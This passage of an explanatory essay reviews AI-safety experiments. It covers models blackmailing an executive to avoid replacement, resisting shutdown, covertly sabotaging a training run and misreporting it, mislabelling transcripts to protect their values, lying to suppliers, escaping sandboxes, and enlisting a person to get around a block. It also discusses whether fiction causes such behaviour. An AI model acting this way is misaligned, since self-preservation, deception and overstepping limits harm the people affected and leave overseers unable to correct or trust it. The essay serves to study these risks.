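The scenario also removed the usual reasons for restraint. In the earlier model of when an agent would attack, *L* is what the agent loses if the attempt fails. A model that Kyle is about to replace has almost nothing to lose, so *L* is close to zero. Blackmail is then worth trying whenever the gain *G* exceeds the weight *C* that the model gives to the harm, however unlikely it is to work. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the researchers' warning that they "forced models into binary choices between failure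 and harm", while real work usually offers some compromise. The researchers also worried about a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model that reads about an affair in a short set of emails may infer that it is supposed to use it, much as an audience expects a gun shown in the first act to be fired later.

Readers of the study argued about how much its results depended on the wording of the instructions. Wyatt Walls ran a test suggesting that the models' self-preservation came from a single line about their ability to continue pursuing their goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without that line. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who had called the research "deeply, offensively unserious", rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic and give the model less reason to suspect the company of wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4 still very often schemed to preserve itself, which he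 found more alarming than the original result. His test deserves more weight than most replications because he had expected the opposite outcome. He did agree with Walls that the line about goals seemed to matter.

Lynch tried hundreds of prompts before finding ones that made Claude resort to blackmail, so the high rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail somebody in an ordinary office. But the same prompts worked unchanged on models from other companies, which suggests that he hadn't just found a quirk of Claude's.

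The models' behaviour also varied with whether they believed the scene was real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, because something else in the model's reasoning might have influenced both. A later experiment on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested the cause more directly. Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents awareness of being tested, and the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. So a model's good behaviour in a safety test can depend partly on its recognising the test, a problem Bostrom described in his account of the treacherous turn.

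A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). That aim explains why the story includes an affair and an executive who is suffocating, and it is a good reason not to treat the scenario as typical. It has no bearing on whether the models did what the researchers reported. Anthropic has since offered an explanation of the behaviour and trained later models to avoid it.

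### Covert interference and false labels

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent for a fictional team at an AI company. The team plans a training run that will remove another model's ability to examine itself. The agent has objected that the other model could no longer withdraw its consent, and the project's leader has overruled the agent and restricted where it can post.

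The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training run in 19 of its 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In the run the researchers describe most fully, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would start it again. So it interfered covertly, reported that everything had gone well, and admitted what it had done only when the project's leader asked direct questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though many did so openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work without permission in 13 of its 20 runs and told the team about it.

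Gemini was trying to stop one training run, which is a tightly bounded goal. It had a reason to deceive the team because the team disagreed and could undo anything it did openly. For the same reason, HAL and Wintermute hid what they were doing from people who could stop them.

Lynch and colleagues urge caution about the numbers because they were searching for failures and developed this scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model with a low rate may have a different weakness that nobody has found. The samples are also small, so 11 secret cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and none in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

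Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. Unlike Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail study, it did not behave better when it suspected a test, but there were too few runs for the comparison to mean much.

Another of their experiments bears on whether an AI would protect its goals from retraining. The researchers showed models transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction, such as to help maintain a system for mass surveillance, and asked whether it had followed its instructions. The correct label was "non-compliant", but they also told the models that transcripts with this label would help train future models not to behave that way. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that the "compliant" label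 would have this effect, it gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

The transcripts and the correct answers were the same in both versions, so the models must have been responding to what the label would do. This resembles what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity, except that the prompt didn't specify whether the model in training would be the one giving the label or another Claude. The models tried to keep certain values from changing, though Southan, Ward and Semler may be right that an agent can let its goals change without being irrational. When the models could decline to give a label, most did so, but the Claude models still gave between 4.4% and 26.7% wrong labels. Models from other companies made far fewer errors in the original version. That doesn't prove they are more honest, because the researchers had chosen refusals that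 Claude models tend to approve of.

Of these tests, a third scenario most closely resembles that of a confined AI that needs a person to let it out. Claude Opus 4.5, under the name Atlas, works for a fictional version of Anthropic and finds evidence that the company is about to exaggerate how safe its new model is. It reports this to its superiors, who tell it to drop the matter. After the release, it tries to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocks the message. Atlas then turns to Jenny, a junior researcher afraid of losing her job. It sends her the evidence, tells her what outsiders are saying about the false result, and warns her that the files may soon disappear. Eventually it helps her write an innocent-sounding question for a channel that other companies read.

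Atlas also told Jenny about the risks and said that it wouldn't ask her to sacrifice her career. Lynch and colleagues saw real moral conflict in its reasoning, not calculated manipulation. Most of what it did was honest persuasion, and a human whistleblower might have done the same. But when Jenny hesitated, it kept returning with new reasons for urgency, and it got her to do what its own restrictions prevented it from doing. Another AI played Jenny, so the case isn't evidence of whether a real employee would have agreed. The researchers had forbidden the other characters to hint at going outside the company, so the case does show that a model can look for a person to help it get around a restriction without anyone suggesting it.

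### A shutdown in the middle of a quiz

In the blackmail study, people were about to replace the model for reasons it might have thought wrong. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran a much simpler test. They gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them to request each new problem with a command. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to keep answering problems.

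*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers made it clear that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the instruction took priority "over literally any other instruction".

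Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that the models might have been unsure what the researchers wanted. They told three leading models that shutdown took priority and that the way to bring it about was to keep requesting problems. Resistance disappeared completely. It also disappeared when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

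This is good evidence against a strong wish to survive, which should have shown when the models learned that they would be wiped. It is weaker evidence against the convergence thesis, because a model that wants to finish a quiz has a reason to keep running until the end, whether or not it cares about existing. The original result fits that explanation well, and the clearer instructions then gave the models a higher priority than finishing. The maths problems were also a bounded task, so under this argument a model would have no reason to resist after answering the last one. The practical difficulty is that people have to foresee a conflict before they can write an instruction to resolve it.

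Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, and that without further work some future models probably will too. But he denies that the study supports the claim that they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe. He points out that continuing the quiz harmed nobody, that this was a single study of a single task, and that once the instructions were clearer the problem was largely confined to one of the 13 models. The point about harm is the most important, because continuing to do arithmetic after being told to stop shows how a model weighs one instruction against another, but not how it would weigh an instruction against people's lives. The emergency-call scenario did put a life at stake and had worse results, but it was too contrived to settle the question.

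Language models don't always follow clear instructions. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which Gemini ran as an independent agent and was told to "comply gracefully" with any shutdown. When its operator asked it to finish up, it first made a public copy of its memory and asked readers to copy it too. The operator told it to take the copy down, and it did, but it secretly kept another one. The researchers found this example by looking for failures, and they don't report how often this happens.

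### What models write about paperclips

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), named after Bostrom's example, introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks for measuring instrumental convergence in language models. The tasks give a model a chance to evade shutdown, hack into computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to share its developers' aims, or deceive people in some other way. A second model then judges whether the response shows instrumentally convergent reasoning.

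In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the tasks to study how these behaviours change during reinforcement learning. If rewarding a model for success teaches it to pursue goals, one might expect the behaviours to become more common as training goes on. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. In the last stage of training, the model practised problems whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics and code.

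| Stage of training | Tasks with a harmful response, out of 76 |
|---|---|
| After learning from examples of good answers | 19 |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 35 |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 9 |

Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have first raised the rate and then lowered it. Alparslan and colleagues would have concluded that it made the model more dangerous if they had tested only the copy at 200 steps, and they would have missed the rise if they had tested only the first and last copies. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell overall, from about 36% to 22%.

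These numbers are not very reliable. A different model agreed with the first judge on only 55% of the responses from step 200, barely better than chance, though agreement was 88% at the end of training. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. If training taught the model to think at greater length, some later responses may have looked harmless only because the limit cut them off before the model reached a plan.

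Even a reliable score would measure what a model writes about a situation, not how it acts in that situation. A model that describes how a paperclip machine would avoid shutdown may be pursuing a goal, or it may only be answering the question. The training also differed from the paperclip maximizer's situation because each maths problem was bounded. The model got its reward for a correct answer, and seizing another computer wouldn't have made the answer more correct. Training on long projects that involve money or other agents might have a different effect.

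### Selling snacks for a year

Vending-Bench gives models a goal much closer to the paperclip maximizer's. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The model's score is its average final balance over five runs. BusinessDay reports that Andon Labs, which created the simulation, told Claude Opus 4.6 to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. Claude started with $500 and finished with about $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and $3,591 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

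According to Andon Labs, as quoted in Inc., Claude fixed prices with competitors, deceived other players, lied to suppliers about buying only from them, and lied to customers about refunds. Nobody had told Claude to lie, though the instruction to do "whatever it takes" comes close to permitting it.

The goal has no upper limit, because a larger balance is always better, but only money earned within the year counts. A model therefore has no reason to take over anything that would make money only later. Within the year, lying can help a model in the same way that hiding helped the 1,000-day agent. The people who might object are suppliers and customers, and making up a story about a rival's lower price takes almost no effort.

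Later Claude models had much the same goal but behaved quite differently from one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still fixed prices, though less than its predecessors, but otherwise showed none of their deception. It also made less money. Its honesty may have been the reason, but it also did worse on a separate benchmark, Blueprint-Bench 2, so it may just have been less capable at this sort of work. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the deception returned. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that it had a cheaper competing offer as a negotiating tactic, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

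Fable 5 gained control of a competitor's supplies to make more money, which is power-seeking on a tiny scale. Opus 4.8 had the same goal but didn't do this, so the instruction to maximise money did not make the deception inevitable. The difference must lie in the AIs themselves, perhaps in how good they are at spotting such opportunities or in how averse they are to cheating, which is *C* in the earlier model.

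In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182. It invented bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* notes that a simulation does not prove how the model would run a real business. A model that recognises the simulation may treat it as a game and deceive others in ways it otherwise would not, as honest people do when they bluff at poker.

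None of the tests described here compares open-ended goals with bounded ones. Andon Labs could do this by giving half the agents a bounded goal, such as reaching $5,000 by the end of the year. If those agents lied as often as the others until they reached $5,000 and then stopped, that would suggest the goal affects how long a model keeps deceiving people more than whether it starts. If they hardly lied at all, the absence of a limit would seem much more important.

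### A model that learned to cheat

Gwern's HQU escapes to get reward, but one of his readers objected that training doesn't obviously produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's later attempt to produce a similar system by training a large Claude model on many tasks that it could pass by cheating. The researchers regarded the result as "a plausible proxy for what a real training run might look like" if a company made little effort to prevent cheating.

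The model, called Hacker-Opus, cheated on its training tasks. In simulated tests, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole login details, and attacked computers belonging to the company and to outsiders to steal an answer key. It was willing to tamper with the program that calculated its reward. It also helped a person who asked for help with weapons, which earlier safety training is supposed to prevent.

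The theft of the answer key is a clear case of taking harmful steps toward an ordinary goal. Answering a test question honestly doesn't require other people's computers, but they are useful to a system whose only goal is the right mark. Breitner wondered whether an AI would look for a flaw in the software that checks its proofs, and Hacker-Opus seems like a system that would.

It is harder to say whether its goal was open-ended. A test has a maximum mark, so a model with the answer key has nothing more to gain from that test. A system that valued reward in general would also want to secure its future rewards, as HQU did, so it would have a lasting reason to control the machines that award them. Tampering with the reward program is weak evidence of such a goal, but a habit of taking every available shortcut could produce the same behaviour. Neither explanation accounts very well for the model's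 help with weapons, which did not raise its marks. That help suggests that the training had damaged the model's restraint more widely, lowering its *C* as well as its honesty.

The experiment shows that a training process can produce this behaviour when the people running it let the model earn rewards by cheating. It can't show that any model now in use behaves this way, because Anthropic set out to make a bad one.

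### Outside the staged scenes

Some tests have affected real systems. Tangermann recalls Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that Claude Mythos had escaped from a sandbox during testing. Researchers had challenged the model to break out and send a message to the researcher in charge, and it did both. Because the model was assigned to escape, the test doesn't show what it would have done unprompted. The escape is still relevant to confinement, because Yudkowsky's game assumes that an AI has to persuade a guard to release it, and Mythos got out without doing so.

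In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked into the systems of three organisations during testing. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that a group of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test ends when the model completes it, so these incidents look more like overreach on bounded tasks than the start of an open-ended pursuit of resources. They still show that models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones, and that a model without an ambitious goal can cross a boundary its developers thought it would respect.

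An agent known as MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permission to act without supervision. After a volunteer who maintains the library rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision.

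This case is the closest of these to the plot of the stories. An AI agent had a task, a person blocked it, and the agent tried to pressure him by harming his reputation. But it acted in public and didn't hide what it wanted, so it was more like Colossus than Wintermute. Getting one change accepted is also a bounded goal. If the agent's owner had told it to contribute as much as it could to free software, its goal was open-ended, but a single rejection would have done little to hinder that goal, and the agent could have contributed to another project instead.

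The attack also looks like a poor plan. A maintainer is less likely to accept work from someone who has just insulted them in public, and other maintainers will probably hear about it. An agent that carefully compared the expected results of its actions would have had good reason to apologise, improve the code and try again. But people often write angry posts about this kind of rejection, and a model trained on their writing would have had plenty of examples to follow.

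## Whether stories about hostile AI shape how models behave

Language models learn from many stories about hostile AI, and pretraining teaches them to produce likely continuations of text. If a scene resembles the opening of such a story, in which a computer faces shutdown and has a secret it could use against the man responsible, a likely continuation is that the computer uses the secret. On this hypothesis, a model that blackmails an executive is continuing a familiar kind of story, and the people who wrote warnings about such machines have helped cause the behavior they feared.

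Gwern imagined much the same thing in 2022, when he had HQU take its plan from a web page about Clippy. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who led the work on the first power-seeking theorems, argued in a March 2025 essay that AI companies should take the effect seriously. He called it self-fulfilling misalignment and proposed remedies such as keeping some text about misaligned AI out of training and adding more about AI that behaves well. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

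Turner has noticed that models often misbehave in just the ways that people had predicted online. The predictions may simply have been right, researchers may mostly find the behaviour they look for, or models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

A model can act on a description of a behaviour without seeing an example of it. Transformer describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar has happened by accident. Anthropic reported that Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had learned from published transcripts of an earlier Anthropic study. The hypothesis therefore covers research material as well as science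 fiction.

### Four models trained on different text

The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to train models from scratch and vary the text about AI in their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most material about AI removed, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving badly, and for the other, they described systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

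The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the questions from articles, interviews and textbooks about AI safety. One question, inspired by *AI 2027*, puts the model in charge of designing its successor. The model can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly follow the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad option, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the answers.

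| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

The scores are for the questions taken from articles. The post-training scores come from a test in which the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The added documents described situations very like those in the questions, which could partly explain the fall from 45% to 9%. To check this, the researchers held back 1,503 questions from textbooks and wrote no documents about them. The score on these questions fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

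The evidence that bad examples do harm is less clear. A model that guessed would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% might only mean that the model had become less consistent. After post-training, it scored better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear picture of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only in the last tenth or so of pretraining, the score rose to 67%, which is hard to explain by guessing, and it was still 42% after post-training. They don't have a good explanation for why timing matters so much.

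In this study, training on fiction helped far less than training on the documents about specific dilemmas. The researchers rewrote thousands of out-of-copyright stories to include a kindly AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. One possible reason for the weaker result is that most of a novel's words go to scenery and plot. Another is that a model this small can't generalize from a pleasant companion in a story to what it should do about its own successor.

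The models were also too small to do realistic office work, so the study measures which option a model picks, not what it would do with an email account. The researchers removed nearly all text about AI at once, so the study can't show whether the drop from 45% to 31% came from removing novels, news or research papers.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic studied a larger model that had already misbehaved. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with three possible explanations for why Claude 4 models blackmailed Kyle Johnson. The training meant to make Claude behave well might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. Training on other tasks, such as coding, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

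They think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail largely because its safety training differed from the test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, whereas the test had Claude working alone with an email account. They believe Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would be expected to do.

Their first piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scene had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but apparently less about how an AI with another name should behave. Misbehaviour was still quite common under the name Claude, so the name is only part of the explanation.

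The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AIs in general would behave. They trained it on 14 million tokens (roughly 10 million words) of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's principles. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, yet the model misbehaved significantly less in the tests. The comparison model had no training at this stage, so the experiment doesn't rule out that training on other text would have helped too. The results from Tice and colleagues make that less likely, since adding bad examples late in pretraining raised their scores.

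A larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories in which the AI shows good mental health, such as by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would work as well.

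They had first tried a more obvious remedy, training Claude on about 10,000 scenes much like the tests, in which the AI always resists temptation. This reduced average misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the scenes also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, produced the same improvement.

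These results fit less well with the version of the story hypothesis in which Claude merely memorised a plot where the cornered computer fights back. If that were the cause, training on thousands of scenes with the opposite ending should have helped more. Material about the AI's character and why it acts as it does was more effective. Learning the right ending also seems to carry over poorly to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenes like these, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test.

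### What the headlines left out

The news coverage was more confident than the experiments justify. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to science fiction, but later calls the explanation plausible and says it is harder to know whether it is complete. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic thinks fictional stories on the internet are the reason.

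Anthropic encouraged the view that fiction was to blame. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the main source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include news reports and research papers as well as novels. The technical account is more cautious, saying that the model "most likely learned" its expectations from science fiction. The public summary attributes the behavior to the pretrained model and doesn't mention science fiction as the source.

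None of Anthropic's experiments removed text about hostile AI from the pretraining data to see whether the blackmail disappeared. Training Claude on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't show that stories about hostile AI caused it. Claude could have learned about blackmail from crime novels or from news about human blackmailers and still have benefited from reading about an honest AI. Tice and colleagues did remove text about hostile AI, but their models couldn't have taken the blackmail test.

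### What later training undoes

Critics told the AI Futures Project that publishing its scenario, *AI 2027*, might help to bring it about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answers that post-training has much more influence than pretraining on how models behave. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. It also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model read invented documents claiming that Claude often cheats to earn rewards. The model cheated more afterwards, but the tendency dropped sharply after any further training that addressed its behaviour.

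One reader found this too dismissive and replied that an AI might still play characters from pretraining in situations far enough from anything in its post-training. Anthropic later adopted essentially the same explanation for the blackmail.

Results seem to conflict on how long the effects of training on documents last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a little contrary training could remove similar benefits. They invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers that follow a fair-minded Charter, and others on documents about dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both approaches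 gave the same answer.

When the two approaches later gave different answers, the model that had read about the Charter followed it 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the Charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the Charter about as much as before. In another version, which used reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the Charter while reasoning but then chose the cheaper crew.

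The results probably differ because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which agreed with the text the model had already been trained on, while the 164 examples contradicted that text. Such text seems to matter most where later training is ambiguous or doesn't address the behaviour in question. Baines and colleagues tested a simple invented task, mostly with one run per condition, and they expect AI companies to have better methods than theirs. But they also cite work from March 2026 by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that such effects tend to disappear when models are later trained to reason.

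Even so, post-training may hide what a model learned earlier without removing it. A summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that when the small models went through further, harmless training, their scores moved back towards what they had been before post-training. Customers often train models further, so a model that behaves well at release could lose some of that good behaviour later.

### Imitation or a means to an end

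A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article disagrees that stories about hostile AI shape how models behave. The writer thinks fictional machines resist shutdown because it is reasonable from their point of view, and that real ones would resist for the same reason. If so, models could behave like fictional machines without copying them.

If models are imitating stories, their behaviour should change with the AI's name, how dramatic the scene is and the text they were trained on. If they are reasoning about means and ends, their behaviour should change with their goal and how much the harmful act would help them achieve it.

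The effect of changing the AI's name supports imitation, because blackmail would be just as useful under another name and an agent that cared only about results would ignore the change. The effect of unrelated stories also supports imitation, because they didn't change what the model could gain. But one result from the original study fits poorly with the idea that models knowingly play a part. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle far less often when it concluded that the scene was a test, which is when playing along would have been safest.

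Some results that look like evidence of instrumental reasoning could also come from models imitating fiction. In that study, models rarely did harm unless they had something to gain by it, but the same is true of characters in well-written thrillers. One model reasoned that it was there to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". The convergence thesis predicts this argument, but a writer would also be likely to give it to a fictional AI such as HAL.

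Duller situations are more useful for telling the explanations apart. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. The researchers ran each job in eight versions so that they could change one feature at a time. Models took the shortcut in 5.1% of the 1,680 runs.

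Models took the shortcut far more often when it was useful. They broke the rules in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked and only the shortcut could finish the job, a rise of 15.7 percentage points. In two other versions, where the shortcut was allowed, models took it about 8% of the time when it helped and about 0.5% of the time when it was useless. Telling models that success was critical made no difference, nor did the study's "existential framing". Both changes should have had some effect if the models had been responding to drama.

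In one blocked job, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, so it took them from another team's account and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. In the same position, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the job unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none, so an incentive alone was not enough to produce the behaviour. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users, and they say that the behaviour alone doesn't confirm the convergence thesis. Alparslan and colleagues likewise treat convergence as a conditional claim that researchers have to support by observing what models do.

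Imitation could still explain some of this behavior, because people also bend the rules when the proper channel is blocked, and they have written about it at length. But then the models would be imitating office workers under pressure, and removing stories like *The Terminator* from their training data would not change the behavior.

Both explanations may hold for the same act. To continue a story about a cunning machine convincingly, a model has to work out what would serve the machine's goal. It could learn the character in pretraining and then reason its way to the plan. In the earlier model of when an agent would attack, the situation largely determines *G*, what there is to gain, while training influences *C*, the weight the agent gives to harming people. Safety training seems to have raised *C* more for the character called Claude than for other AIs. Once a model is playing a character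 with a low *C*, the convergence argument applies to it much as it would to any other agent. The Next Web observes that it makes little difference to Kyle whether the message in his inbox came from a real wish to survive or a perfect imitation of one.

A model can pick up a character from minor details in its training text. The researcher Owain Evans, interviewed by Qureshi (2026), describes a model trained on small facts about Adolf Hitler's tastes, such as his favourite composer, which a safety audit would not have flagged. The model inferred whose tastes they were and began to identify as Hitler.

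The difference between the explanations matters more for what to expect next. If imitation is the main cause, developers can reduce the problem by changing what models read and by covering more situations in post-training. AI Futures Project expects the other cause to grow, because companies increasingly train models by rewarding success on hard problems. It thinks this training will itself teach models to seek success and power. Anthropic's reward-seeking Hacker-Opus partly supports this, since it learned to cheat from rewards rather than from stories about cheating. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

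### The case for better stories

Ed Finn (2026) thinks people have been bad parents to their machines. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* compares training on *The Terminator* and *2001* to telling toddlers about every bad decision in history, with only an occasional uplifting tale. Finn thinks models, like people, can imagine only what their experience gives them to work with, which he calls their "imagination diet". In his view, rules are not enough because a model also needs to see somebody apply them. He would like stories to give models something like a conscience that works in situations nobody foresaw, though he doesn't expect this to be any easier than it is with people.

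Finn accepts the science fiction explanation more readily than the evidence allows, but his remedy doesn't depend on it. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, with scores of 9% and 31% respectively (lower is better). So writers needn't stop inventing hostile machines, and AI companies needn't remove every copy of *Neuromancer* from their training data. AI Futures Project, which is sceptical of the explanation, similarly argues that if bad stories can make an AI worse, a million good ones should make it better, and that one more frightening scenario makes very little difference.

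The kind of story matters. Giving Huckleberry Finn a cheerful companion had little effect. The documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often described an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, and Anthropic's stories narrate the character's reasons as well as its actions. A useful training story might therefore put a computer in HAL's position, with a ship to run, a secret to keep and a crew that wants to disconnect it. The computer would consider locking the crew out, explain to itself why it shouldn't, and then let them in.
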